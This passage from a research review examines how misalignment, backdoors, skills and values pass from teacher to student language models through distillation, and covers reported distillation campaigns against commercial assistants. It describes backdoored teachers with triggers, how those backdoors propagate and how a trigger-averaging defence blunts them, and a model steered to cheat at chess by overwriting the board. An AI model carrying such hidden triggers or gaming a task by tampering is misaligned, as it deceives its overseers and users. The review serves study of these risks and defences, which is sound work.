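|---|---|---|
| Llama | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo | 34.4% | 33.8% |

The grades on acceptable answers help to explain this. Suppose someone asks whether to put all their savings into one company's shares. The student begins with "Yes" 5 per cent of the time and "No" otherwise, while the misaligned teacher says "Yes" 80 per cent of the time. The student gets a grade of $\ln(0.80/0.05) = +2.77$ for "Yes" and $\ln(0.20/0.95) = -1.56$ for "No". With learning rate $\eta$, the average change in the log-odds of "Yes" is

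$$\underbrace{2\eta \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 2.77}_{\text{reward for "Yes"}} + \underbrace{2\eta \times 0.95 \times 0.05 \times 1.56}_{\text{penalty for "No"}} = 0.26\eta + 0.15\eta$$

Discarding every answer that begins with "Yes" removes the reward but leaves the penalty, which is 36 per cent of the total. The penalty continues until the student writes "Yes" as often as the teacher does. However, Song and Zheng point out that such penalties have little effect on a token the student almost never writes.

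The test therefore shows that on-policy distillation doesn't depend on openly misaligned responses, but the student's own probabilities may still matter. A response can also pass the filter while containing some tokens that lean towards the teacher's behaviour.

### Separating the teacher from the text

Text-only distillation trains the student only on the teacher's text, while logit distillation lets a developer take text from one model and probabilities from another. Askin and colleagues did this with two Qwen3-14B models, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on sports summaries. Both models wrote responses to the same harmless prompts, and each supplied the probabilities for both sets of responses. The table shows how often the students gave misaligned answers to four kinds of question.

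| Teacher | Source of text | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

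The whole pattern of rates changed with the teacher, but no rate moved by more than 5 points when the text came from a different source. Text from another model family also made little difference. Students of misaligned Qwen teachers averaged 62.4 per cent with text from Qwen, 59.9 with text from OLMo and 58.9 with text from Llama.

Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears and the data determine how much of it passes on. In these experiments, most of the data's effect came from the prompts. Switching from general questions to maths cut transfer by more than half, whereas changing which model answered the same questions had a small effect.

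The teacher's task also mattered more than its subject. Qwen students trained by logit distillation averaged 56.8 per cent when their teachers were misaligned on tutoring and 20.5 per cent when their teachers were misaligned on summarising. The averages ranged only from 38.4 to 41.1 per cent when grouped by the teacher's subject.

### Aligned teachers undo the damage

Askin and colleagues also tested the reverse, with misaligned students and the original aligned model as the teacher. All three methods reduced misalignment on the general prompts to about the original model's level. With logit distillation, the average rate fell from 75.3 to 0.4 per cent for Llama and from 70.1 to 0.6 per cent for Qwen.

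They then replaced the general prompts and responses with 800 of the harmful examples that had originally made each student misaligned. Training on the text alone would have taught the student to give harmful answers. When the student was trained on the aligned teacher's probabilities for that text, the rate fell to 3.3 per cent for Llama and 0.4 per cent for Qwen.

Aligned teachers passed on nearly all of their alignment, while misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' original safety training makes alignment easier to restore. Filtering can't fully explain the difference, because on-policy students fell short of their misaligned teachers even without filtering.

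### A teacher with a backdoor

In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, and usually refused them otherwise, to compare methods. The student was an ordinary Llama-3.2-3B, and the teacher was a fine-tuned copy of the same model. About 2 per cent of the 9,600 training prompts contained the trigger. Each method trained the student for 150 updates at the same learning rate, and all except the text-only method used the teacher's full probabilities.

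| Method | Complies with trigger | Complies without trigger | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, reverse KL | 89.2% ± 8.8 | 15.8% ± 13.8 | 73.3 ± 11.8 |
| Logit, forward KL | 61.7% ± 7.6 | 8.3% ± 2.9 | 53.3 ± 5.8 |
| Text-only | 56.7% ± 10.4 | 6.7% ± 2.9 | 50.0 ± 13.2 |
| Reverse KL on teacher's text | 53.3% ± 2.9 | 16.7% ± 12.6 | 36.7 ± 10.4 |

The difference column is the best measure of the backdoor, because a student with no backdoor would still score 100 per cent in the first column if it complied with every harmful request. On-policy distillation also leads in the difference column, but its lead is less certain than in the first. If the error ranges are standard deviations over three runs, as they appear to be, its 20-point lead over logit distillation is about 2.6 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with so few runs.

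Fu and colleagues also tested with greedy decoding, which can exaggerate differences between methods. If one token decides whether the student complies, a student with a 55 per cent chance of complying on every triggered prompt scores 100 per cent, while one with a 45 per cent chance scores zero.

The two reverse-KL methods differ only in who writes the text, and letting the student write it doubled the difference between triggered and clean prompts. The comparison has no student trained with forward KL on its own text, so we can't tell from it whether student-written text helps with every loss. Piskorz and colleagues tested that combination on ordinary skills, distilling 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students. With forward KL, the students averaged 71 to 73 per cent on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, whoever wrote the text and at both learning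 rates tested. With reverse KL, the averages ranged from 35 to 72 per cent. Reverse KL on the teacher's text may therefore have done badly in the backdoor experiment partly because Fu and colleagues used one learning rate for every method.

On-policy distillation also passed on the backdoor between models of different sizes, including from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher to an 8-billion-parameter student. Across four pairings, students complied with 31.7 to 71.7 per cent of triggered requests when only 0.5 per cent of training prompts contained the trigger. Harmless triggered behaviours also passed on. With triggers in 2 per cent of prompts, students wrote in a pirate style in 69 to 77 per cent of triggered answers. The training prompts for all these students included the trigger, so the results don't show whether a backdoor can pass on when the trigger is absent from training.

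### Erasing the difference the trigger makes

Fu and colleagues next changed the teacher's signal to find out which part of it passed on the backdoor. They paired each triggered prompt with a clean version that had the same meaning. After the same response prefix, let $\ell_T$ be the teacher's log-probabilities with the trigger and $\ell_C$ its log-probabilities without it. They replaced both with

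$$\log\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{\ell_C+\ell_T}{2}\right)$$

so that the teacher's signal was the same for both prompts. Suppose the teacher must either refuse or comply, and refuses with probability 0.95 on the clean prompt and 0.05 on the triggered one. Averaging the log-probabilities gives 0.5 for each option on both prompts. The student may still learn to comply sometimes, but the signal gives it no reason to treat the two prompts differently.

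In all four pairings, compliance on triggered prompts fell substantially, and the difference between triggered and clean prompts shrank to near zero. Fu and colleagues then restored the teacher's differences but swapped the triggered and clean signals in half the pairs. This also weakened the backdoor and in some cases reversed it.

The first result is almost inevitable given the loss, but together the two tests show that seeing the trigger in training isn't enough to create the backdoor. Large differences in the teacher's probabilities aren't enough either if they don't consistently occur with the trigger. As in Askin and colleagues' experiments, discarding the student's harmful responses before grading didn't stop the transfer.

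A defence based on the same idea rewords suspicious parts of each prompt and compares the teacher's probabilities on the two versions. If the probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the student learns from the reworded version. This cut compliance on triggered prompts from 89.2 to 15.0 per cent.

### Why the list errors passed on so slowly

Reverse KL on student-written text passed on the planted list errors, the misalignment and the backdoor, but the experiments differed in many other ways.

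| | List error | Misalignment | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's rate | 19–22% | 83% | At least 85% |
| Teacher | Larger model | Copy of the student's starting model | Copy of the student's starting model |
| Updates × responses per update | 42 × 128 | About 450 × 8 | 150 × 64 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Result of on-policy distillation | Under 0.1 points added | 67% misaligned | 89% with trigger |

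How often the teacher showed the behaviour doesn't explain the contrast, because a teacher that made the list error in 78 per cent of samples still passed on nothing in 42 updates. The number of opportunities to learn doesn't explain it either, because the list students reached the critical decision about 5,400 times, once per response, while the backdoor students saw only about 190 triggered prompts.

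A better-supported explanation is how often the student already shows the behaviour. Li and colleagues tested this directly for list errors and found that a Qwen3 student picked up the error quickly once it appeared in about 0.11 per cent of the student's samples. Askin and colleagues' starting model gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time, about 60 times that rate, though its rate on the harmless training prompts was probably lower. They didn't vary the starting rate, so the explanation fits their results but remains untested for misalignment.

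A trait may also pass on faster if it affects many positions. The list error depended on one decision per response, and enlarging the small gradient at that decision was enough to pass the error on. Misalignment can affect word choice and tone throughout a response, and its transfer through human-written maths solutions suggests that it alters the teacher's probabilities even in unrelated text. But Askin and colleagues didn't measure how much of the gradient came from each position.

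This explanation is harder to apply to the backdoor, because triggered prompts made up only 2 per cent of training, but in those prompts the trigger could change the teacher's probabilities at every position of the response. Refusing and complying are also broad behaviours that a student already has, whereas the list students had to learn to stop at a point where they almost never stopped before.

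Longer training can also pass on behaviour that shorter training does not. Some list students acquired the error when training continued to 210 updates. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a backdoored teacher to train a 3-billion-parameter student to refuse harmful requests, with 1,000 clean prompts and 10 that contained the trigger. The student first learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger, and only later learned to comply when the trigger was present. It complied with about a third of triggered requests before distillation, almost none after 8 passes through the prompts, and 67 per cent after 16.

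Training length can't fully explain misalignment. After one pass, Askin and colleagues' on-policy students had trained on at most 1,200 responses, less than a quarter as many as in the list experiments, but they already gave misaligned answers 34.8 per cent of the time. Their learning rate was much higher, although LoRA training usually needs a higher rate. Raising the rate tenfold in the list experiments added only 0.1 points on average in 42 updates.

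Sharing starting weights with the teacher may have helped the misaligned students pick up the trait, as it does in many subliminal-learning experiments. But the backdoor passed between models of different sizes, so shared weights aren't necessary for every trait. None of these studies planted both a list error and a broad trait in the same teacher and followed them through one training run. Doing so would show how much of the contrast comes from the behaviours themselves.

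## Which skills and conditional behaviours need the full probabilities?

A student model can learn a skill, or even a backdoor, from sampled text unrelated to that skill or backdoor. Training on the teacher's full output probabilities for the same text often transfers more, and in one experiment it partly transferred a skill that sampled tokens did not transfer at all. The difference depends on how much text the student gets and which prompts produced it. No experiment has yet identified a behaviour that can pass through probabilities but never through text.

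### Predicting a random network

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński and colleagues tested a skill that is much harder to put into words than a preference for owls, which takes one sentence to describe. The skill is predicting the outputs of a small, 420-parameter neural network with random weights. The network takes four whole numbers between −50 and 50 and returns four more. For example, the input −4, −16, −3, 25 gives 5, 6, −3, 3. This function could not have been in any language model's training data. The teacher, a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters, needed five passes through 50,000 examples to learn it.

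The researchers scored predictions by $R^2$, the share of the variance they explain. A perfect predictor scores 1, and always answering with the average output scores 0. The teacher scored 0.92. A linear formula, which adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.27, so a model that scores above 0.27 has learned some of the network's more complicated behaviour.

The teacher then extended 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 everyday instructions. A filter removed any text that contained digits or words from the task. The student trained on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, and the filter removed digits and number words from these too. The probabilities therefore couldn't contain open references to the task, whereas those in Tang and colleagues' experiments could contain open references to bears.

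A student trained on these probabilities scored 0.38, while one trained on the sampled tokens of the same text scored 0.00, with a slightly larger average error than always guessing the average. Yet the second student gave four numbers in the right format every time, which the original model did in only 3 of 3,000 answers. The sampled tokens are a noisier signal, and they may have taught only the format because it is the same for every input and a single change in behaviour can produce it, while the function requires many quantities to be right at once. Behrens and Zdeborová saw a similar contrast with memorised labels that were withheld from the student. The student could partly recover them from a teacher's probabilities, but not from the other labels alone.

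The score of 0.38 was the best of three. With two other random networks, students trained on probabilities scored 0.21 and 0.25, just below the linear formulas at 0.27 and 0.26, though both students beat the formula on one output that it predicted poorly. The comparison may also be unfair to sampled tokens, because the student trained on them used the same learning rate as the student trained on probabilities and went through the same text 20 times, which encourages memorisation. With these settings, 260,000 texts were not enough, but more text might have been.

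### Strengthening a skill the student already has

Sampled text was enough to improve letter counting. The task lists 11 to 13 words, many of them obscure, and asks how often a given letter appears in them. The original Qwen3.6 model was right 27.3 per cent of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to 97.6 per cent accuracy. They then had it answer ordinary instructions and discarded anything about letters or spelling. A student trained on the text of 11,000 answers reached 44.1 per cent. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts, stayed at 26.6 per cent.

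The gain roughly doubled when LoRA changed only the attention layers in both teacher and student. These layers move information between positions in the text. The student trained this way reached 59.8 per cent, although its teacher was slightly less accurate than the first. The researchers report no letter-counting student trained on probabilities, so it isn't known whether probabilities would have passed on more. A student from another model family, Nemotron, learned nothing from the teacher's text. It scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control, even though direct training on the task took it to 80.9 per cent.

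Dong and colleagues found that mathematical skill can also pass through unrelated text. They fine-tuned a teacher on school maths problems, then trained students only on number sequences the teacher generated. The more sequences the students saw, the better they did on school problems and on harder competition problems. Scores rose much less when the researchers shuffled which response went with which prompt.

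In both cases the student already had some of the skill. Strengthening an ability may take far less information than building one. That would explain why training on 11,000 answers improved letter counting, while a student trained on 260,000 texts learned nothing of the random function. But the experiments also differed in their text and training settings, and nobody has varied the student's initial ability while keeping the rest the same.

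### Comparison with a steering vector

Blank and colleagues explained preference transfer as the student learning a single steering vector from the teacher's text. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether one vector could also produce these skills. For each task, they optimised a vector directly on correct answers and added it to one layer of the original model, at the last token of the prompt. The table compares these vectors with the best students.

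| Test | Steering vector | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, ordinary inputs ($R^2$) | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Random network, inputs halfway between whole numbers | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Random network, inputs written as words | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Letter counting, answers from 0 to 10 | 48.8% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Letter counting, answers from 11 to 15 | 0.0% | 11.1% | |

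On ordinary inputs to the random network, the vector matched the student. It did much worse on inputs unlike its training examples. On the halfway inputs it fell below the linear formula, while the student stayed slightly above it. Written instructions were weaker still, and the best one raised letter counting only to 29.8 per cent.

The students had therefore learned something this vector could not reproduce, though a vector added at more positions or layers might do better. The researchers also fitted the vector to the task instead of extracting it from the students, so the test doesn't show what training had changed in them.

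### A backdoor learned from numbers

To inherit a backdoor, a student has to learn both a behaviour and the condition that triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 teacher to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name, and in English otherwise. The teacher answered in French for 95.5 per cent of prompts with the female names used in its training. The teacher then continued lists of numbers. The students saw no names and no French, and the probabilities they learned from covered only the 29 tokens that occur in valid number sequences.

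The researchers first trained three students on probabilities, each with its own teacher. They later trained one student on sampled tokens, with far more data but also a different kind of teacher and a different LoRA setting.

| | Probabilities | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct number sequences | 90,000 | 4.5 million |
| Teacher | Fine-tuned with LoRA | Original model with a steering vector |
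| Student's LoRA | Rank 8, attention layers only | Rank 1, all layers |
| French after the teacher's female names | 23.5% | 8.5% (17.0% at best) |
| French after other female names | 20.2% | 8.2% |
| French after male names or no name | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The backdoor can pass through sampled text with its condition intact. The student reached 17.0 per cent two checkpoints before the end of training, then fell to 8.5 per cent. Results also varied among the students trained on probabilities, from 15.0 to 38.8 per cent.

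The table can't show how much extra text it takes to replace the probabilities, because too much else changed. The student trained on sampled tokens first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. The students trained on probabilities had each processed about 1.4 million examples, counting repeats, by the end of their 16 passes. This difference in examples processed is far smaller than the fifty-fold difference in distinct sequences.

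LoRA settings mattered at least as much as the training signal. When teacher and student used rank-8 LoRA on all layers instead of only the attention layers, students trained on probabilities answered in French at most 1.0 per cent of the time.

A rate of zero can also hide partial learning, because the test used greedy decoding. Besides counting French answers, the researchers measured how much a female name, compared with a male one, raised the probability of a French answer relative to an English one. In some runs with sampled tokens, this measure moved towards the teacher's value even though the student never wrote French.

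### Cheating at chess

In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a model plays against a chess engine and can win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board position. They steered a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 teacher towards cheating until it won 90.6 per cent of games. They then trained three students on the teacher's probabilities for the tokens in 100,000 of its number sequences.

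These students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games on average and won 43.2 per cent. The original model tried in 10.9 per cent. Control students, whose teachers were unsteered or steered in random directions, tried in at most 7.3 per cent, so training on numbers did not by itself make a model cheat. Each student's rate comes from only 64 games and has a standard error of about 6 points, but the gap between these students and the controls is many times larger.

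The result extends subliminal learning to a task with many steps. No student trained on sampled tokens, so the result doesn't show that passing on cheating requires the full probabilities. Cheating may also have been easier to pass on than the random function, because the original model already cheated occasionally and a single steering vector had produced the teacher's behaviour.

### Benchmark knowledge and a refusal backdoor

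In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared text and output probabilities more directly. They fine-tuned some teachers on questions from science benchmarks and others to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Each teacher then wrote 3,000 number sequences and 3,000 answers to everyday questions. Students from the Qwen and Gemma families trained either on this text or on the teacher's 1,000 highest probabilities at each position in it. The table gives the average change across four students, in percentage points. The trigger in the last row consists of the words "name", "difference" and "many", which are common in the everyday questions.

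| Teacher's trait | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Everyday answers, text | Everyday answers, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | +3.2 | +1.9 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | +2.3 | +1.9 | +3.2 | +2.5 |
| Refusal when triggered | +0.4 | +4.3 | +0.4 | +56.8 |

Training on text raised benchmark scores about as much as training on the teacher's probabilities. Text barely passed on the backdoor, and no student trained on it refused more than 3.0 per cent of triggered requests. When trained on the teacher's probabilities for everyday answers, the four students refused between 19.0 and 85.5 per cent of triggered requests.

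The benchmark gains are small, and some could be due to chance. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions with four options each, and most of the students started close to the 25 per cent that guessing would give. A gain of 4.8 points is nine or ten more correct answers. The standard error of a single score is about 3 points, and the researchers trained each student only once.

They ran a control on the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, using a teacher without the benchmark training.

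| Training signal | GPQA, control | GPQA, benchmark teacher | ARC, control | ARC, benchmark teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, text | 28.3% | 29.8% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| Numbers, probabilities | 28.3% | 29.3% | 52.0% | 55.5% |
| Everyday answers, text | 26.3% | 31.3% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| Everyday answers, probabilities | 25.8% | 29.8% | 49.0% | 56.7% |

With number sequences, the benchmark teacher's advantage on GPQA is two or three questions. The ARC results are much stronger evidence, since that test has more than 1,100 questions and the teacher had trained on a separate set. But they didn't extend to Gemma, where the smaller student started 11 points below its teacher on ARC and gained less than half a point from any of the four signals.

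It is also unclear what the Qwen student learned. The benchmark teachers had practised answering multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the tests used the same format. In the random-network experiment, sampled text passed on the answer format without the function. The Qwen student may likewise have become better at choosing a letter without knowing more science. A control teacher trained to answer unrelated questions in the same format would help to separate the effect of practising the format from any gain in science knowledge.

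### Do only broad changes leave traces in text?

Mansurov and colleagues suggest that benchmark training changes a teacher broadly, leaving traces even in the number sequences it generates, while a backdoor affects the teacher only when the trigger is present. If so, text sampled without the trigger would teach the student little about the backdoor.

This can't be strictly true. If a backdoor left the teacher's probabilities unchanged on prompts without the trigger, training on those probabilities wouldn't pass the backdoor on either. But the French backdoor did pass through probabilities on prompts that contained no names, so installing it must have changed how the teacher continued lists of numbers. Text sampled from the changed probabilities contains the same change with more noise, and the sampled-token experiment confirmed that a student can learn it, given enough text.

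The rule could still hold in a weaker form, with conditional behaviours needing more text than broad ones. The refusal experiment is a poor test of this because its text-only students saw just 3,000 examples. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, even a simple animal preference often needed more examples than that to transfer clearly.

Refusal rates may also have missed some learning. In the Qwen3-1.7B student trained on the text of everyday answers, the average log-probability per token of the teacher's refusal sentence rose from −4.95 to −2.22 on triggered prompts. In the student trained with probabilities, it rose to −1.06. The text-only student therefore gave the refusal a higher probability than before, but it may have done so on all prompts. The researchers don't report the students' figures for prompts without the trigger.

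A small experiment by Sudarsh Kunnavakkam and a co-author, *can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, suggests that a behaviour can pass through text without the condition that triggers it. Their teacher talked about owls when a prompt began with "mango". Students trained on its answers to ordinary prompts named owls more often than control students did, with or without the trigger word. Some of the answers they filtered out openly discussed owls, so hints may have remained in the rest. The results also varied considerably between test words.

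Letter counting is a problem for the other half of the rule. Like predicting the random network, it is a narrow skill used for one kind of question, yet it passed to the student through a modest amount of text. Training the teacher to count letters could still have changed its ordinary answers broadly, but nobody has measured that. Unless researchers measure how far each kind of training shifts a teacher's probabilities on unrelated prompts before they train any students, they may end up calling a change "broad" only because it passed on.

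The amount the student has to learn from scratch explains the results at least as well. The original models could already count some letters and sometimes cheated at chess, but they had no information about the random function. The backdoors fall in between because the students could already write French or refuse a request and only had to learn when to do so.

### How the prompts limit these results

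All these comparisons depend on the prompts that produced the training data. If some of the everyday questions had contained the whole trigger, the sampled answers would have included open refusals, and students trained only on the text would probably have learned the backdoor, as such students did in Fu, Zheng and colleagues' experiments.

When training prompts contain only part of a backdoor's trigger, probabilities can transfer the backdoor better than text does. If one trigger word, such as "many", makes a teacher slightly more likely to refuse, the sampled answers may contain no refusals, while the probabilities show the increase every time. However, *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) found that probabilities mostly failed to transfer backdoors when the trigger words were rare in the training prompts, and that transfer grew as more of the prompts contained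 at least one trigger word.

The trigger that works best with one set of prompts can work worst with another. After Mansurov and colleagues trained their larger Gemma student on probabilities for everyday answers, it refused 85.5 per cent of the time when the trigger was made of common words and 44.0 per cent when it was the number 86465. After training on probabilities for number sequences, the student refused 2.0 per cent of the time with the common words and 35.0 per cent with the number.

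## How much of an assistant's character can another developer copy from its text?

In most distillation experiments, the researchers control the teacher, can read its probabilities, and often use a copy of the same model as the student. A developer who wants to copy another company's assistant usually has only its text, and trains a student with different starting weights and a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). That text can pass on a good deal of skill and at least some values. There is less evidence about whether it passes on the rest of the assistant's character, such as its manner, the name it uses for itself and the requests it refuses.

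### What an outside developer gets

Text-only distillation is possible even when the teacher and student use different tokenizers, because the student's tokenizer can split the teacher's text again. Incomplete text is a bigger handicap. Many assistants reason at length before they answer, but customers often see only a summary of that reasoning, or none of it. OpenAI calls the hidden part "protected reasoning" and says in its September 2026 post *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it can reveal information the final answer leaves out and help others reproduce the model's abilities.

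OpenAI later tested how much a teacher's exact reasoning helps a student, as part of the work behind its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). It trained students from the same base model on either the teacher's exact reasoning or summaries of the reasoning plus final answers. The students given the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese press report. The result supports OpenAI's decision to hide the reasoning, but it concerns a skill and doesn't show whether hidden reasoning also passes on values. OpenAI has since made the reasoning harder to extract, and in its internal tests the success rate of extraction attempts fell from 54.0 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026).

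Companies have reported large-scale attempts to copy their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its assistant Claude to three Chinese companies, which it says used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewordings of politically sensitive questions |
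| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning as an agent, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, tool use |

OpenAI reported a distillation campaign against its models in July 2026. It counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and the number of suspicious users had risen to 15,000 by 28 July, when the company says it fully stopped the operation. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence for the link, according to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. In a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.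 China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99 per cent less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same range. A cut of that size could greatly slow the copying of skills that need a lot of data, but it may do less to protect a disposition. A campaign of 16 million exchanges cut by 99 per cent would still leave 160,000, and experiments have passed on values with a tenth as many.

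We can't tell from these campaigns how much of Claude's character the companies' models acquired. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that distillation is often one part of a long training process, which obscures the effect of any one teacher. The American think tank CNAS (2026) explains that the developer also chooses the prompts, and can use them to target particular skills. Prompts can also make a teacher write against its usual character. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude produce "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid such topics. A student trained on those answers would learn values that DeepSeek had asked for, even though Claude wrote them.

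### Correct answers that pass on values

In a controlled experiment, *Imprinting* tested whether a student model picks up its teacher's values when the two have different base models and the training text consists only of correct answers to ordinary questions.

The researchers used two copies of Qwen3-32B and 22 short first-person scenarios. Each scenario ended at a decision and had two continuations, one that accepted a harm and one that avoided it. They trained one copy towards the harm-accepting continuations and the other towards the harm-avoiding ones. During training, they also pushed each copy's activations towards the opposite choice, so that it had to learn its assigned choice despite the push.

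In the ManagerBench test, a model runs an operation and must sometimes choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The unmodified Qwen3-32B avoided the harm in 50.6 per cent of these scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 24.9 per cent and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3 per cent. The three models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and instruction following.

The teachers then answered science, technology and mathematics questions from a pool of 16,364. The researchers kept a question only if all three main teachers, and a fourth trained on neutral scenarios, had answered it correctly at least once. For each remaining question, they kept one correct answer from each main teacher. The three training sets therefore had the same questions and contained no wrong answers, harmful requests or refusals.

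The students were three smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B is an older model from the teacher's developer, Ministral-8B is from Mistral, and Granite-4.1-8B is from IBM. The table shows how often the teachers and two of the students avoided harm.

| | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teachers themselves | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% | 31.4 points |
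| Qwen2.5-7B students | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B students | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

The gap between the Qwen students was 88 per cent as large as the gap between their teachers, and for Granite the figure was 75 per cent. The Ministral students were in the same order, but the gap was smaller. These are large effects for answers about science, especially since many animal preferences barely passed between models with different starting weights.

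Students of the harm-avoiding teacher also gave up the goal more often when only property was at risk, as their teacher did. The students had moved along a trade-off between caution and getting the job done, rather than simply becoming better or worse at recognising danger.

The effect was weaker with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Ministral students kept the expected order, but with smaller differences. Qwen students of the harm-avoiding teacher were still more cautious than those of the harm-accepting one, but students of the unmodified teacher did not always fall between them. The Granite students hardly differed. The study did not isolate the cause, but a weak contrast between the teachers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two Mistral teachers differed by 26.8 points, nearly as much as the Qwen teachers.

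The source of the text had no consistent effect on how often students complied with openly harmful requests. This doesn't show that students fail to learn refusal from text, because the teachers themselves complied at almost the same rate. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied 5.5 per cent of the time and the harm-avoiding one 5.0 per cent.

The values did affect how students acted as agents. In another test, an agent had access to a harmful tool while its legitimate method kept failing and pressure to finish the task increased. When the tool's name made the harm obvious, Qwen and Granite students of the harm-accepting teacher chose it more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher, under all six kinds of pressure. When it had an innocent-sounding name, the results were less consistent. *Imprinting* also cites Dang and colleagues, who found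 that unsafe behaviour could pass between model families through records of agents' actions, even after the researchers had cleaned the records.

### Editing the text

*Imprinting* tested two ways a developer might edit the text to keep the teacher's skill but remove its values. The first excluded divergence tokens from the loss. These are the roughly 2 per cent of positions where the two teachers' top-ranked tokens differ. For comparison, the researchers excluded the same number of other positions, chosen at random.

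| Student | Original gap | Random positions excluded | Divergence tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 points | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 points | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Compared with random exclusion, this removed 28 per cent of the gap for Qwen and 64 per cent for Granite, without a significant loss of accuracy on held-out questions. In Schrodi and colleagues' number experiments, a similar exclusion nearly eliminated the transfer of a preference. Some of the gap may have remained here partly because two teachers can share a first choice and still differ in how strongly they favour it. If one teacher writes "however" at some position 60 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, the position doesn't count as a divergence, but the word will appear more often in the second teacher's sampled text.

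An outside developer couldn't easily use this method, because it requires a second version of the teacher with the opposite values, and both versions' predictions at every position.

Paraphrasing the answers needs only another language model. The researchers had each of the three untrained student models rewrite all the teachers' answers, then kept only the questions whose rewritten answers were still correct. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher was still more cautious than the student of the harm-accepting teacher. For Granite students, the gap was 22.2 points when Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers, 14.7 when Ministral did, and 7.3 when Granite did.

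Paraphrasing a teacher's answers adds the rewriter's influence without fully removing the teacher's. When Ministral rewrote the unmodified teacher's answers, a Qwen student trained on them avoided harm 14.5 points less often than before training. When Granite rewrote that teacher's answers, the student avoided harm 18.6 points more often. The 33-point difference between rewriters exceeds the original gap between the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers.

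A summary of an assistant's hidden reasoning is also a kind of rewriting, so it may preserve some of the assistant's values even if it loses much of the skill. But a summary leaves out far more than these paraphrases did, and the OpenAI comparison of summaries with exact reasoning measured only cybersecurity skill.

The teachers' values also passed to students when the students wrote the text. Qwen and Granite students answered 6,943 knowledge questions, and the Qwen3-32B teachers graded their answers under reverse KL, with an adjustment for the different tokenizers. Qwen students avoided harm 28.4 per cent of the time with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8 per cent with the harm-avoiding one, a gap of 7.4 points. For Granite students, the rates were 33.4 and 42.5 per cent, a gap of 9.1 points. Both gaps are much smaller than those from training on the teachers' text, but the two experiments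 used different questions and training settings.

### On-policy training without probabilities

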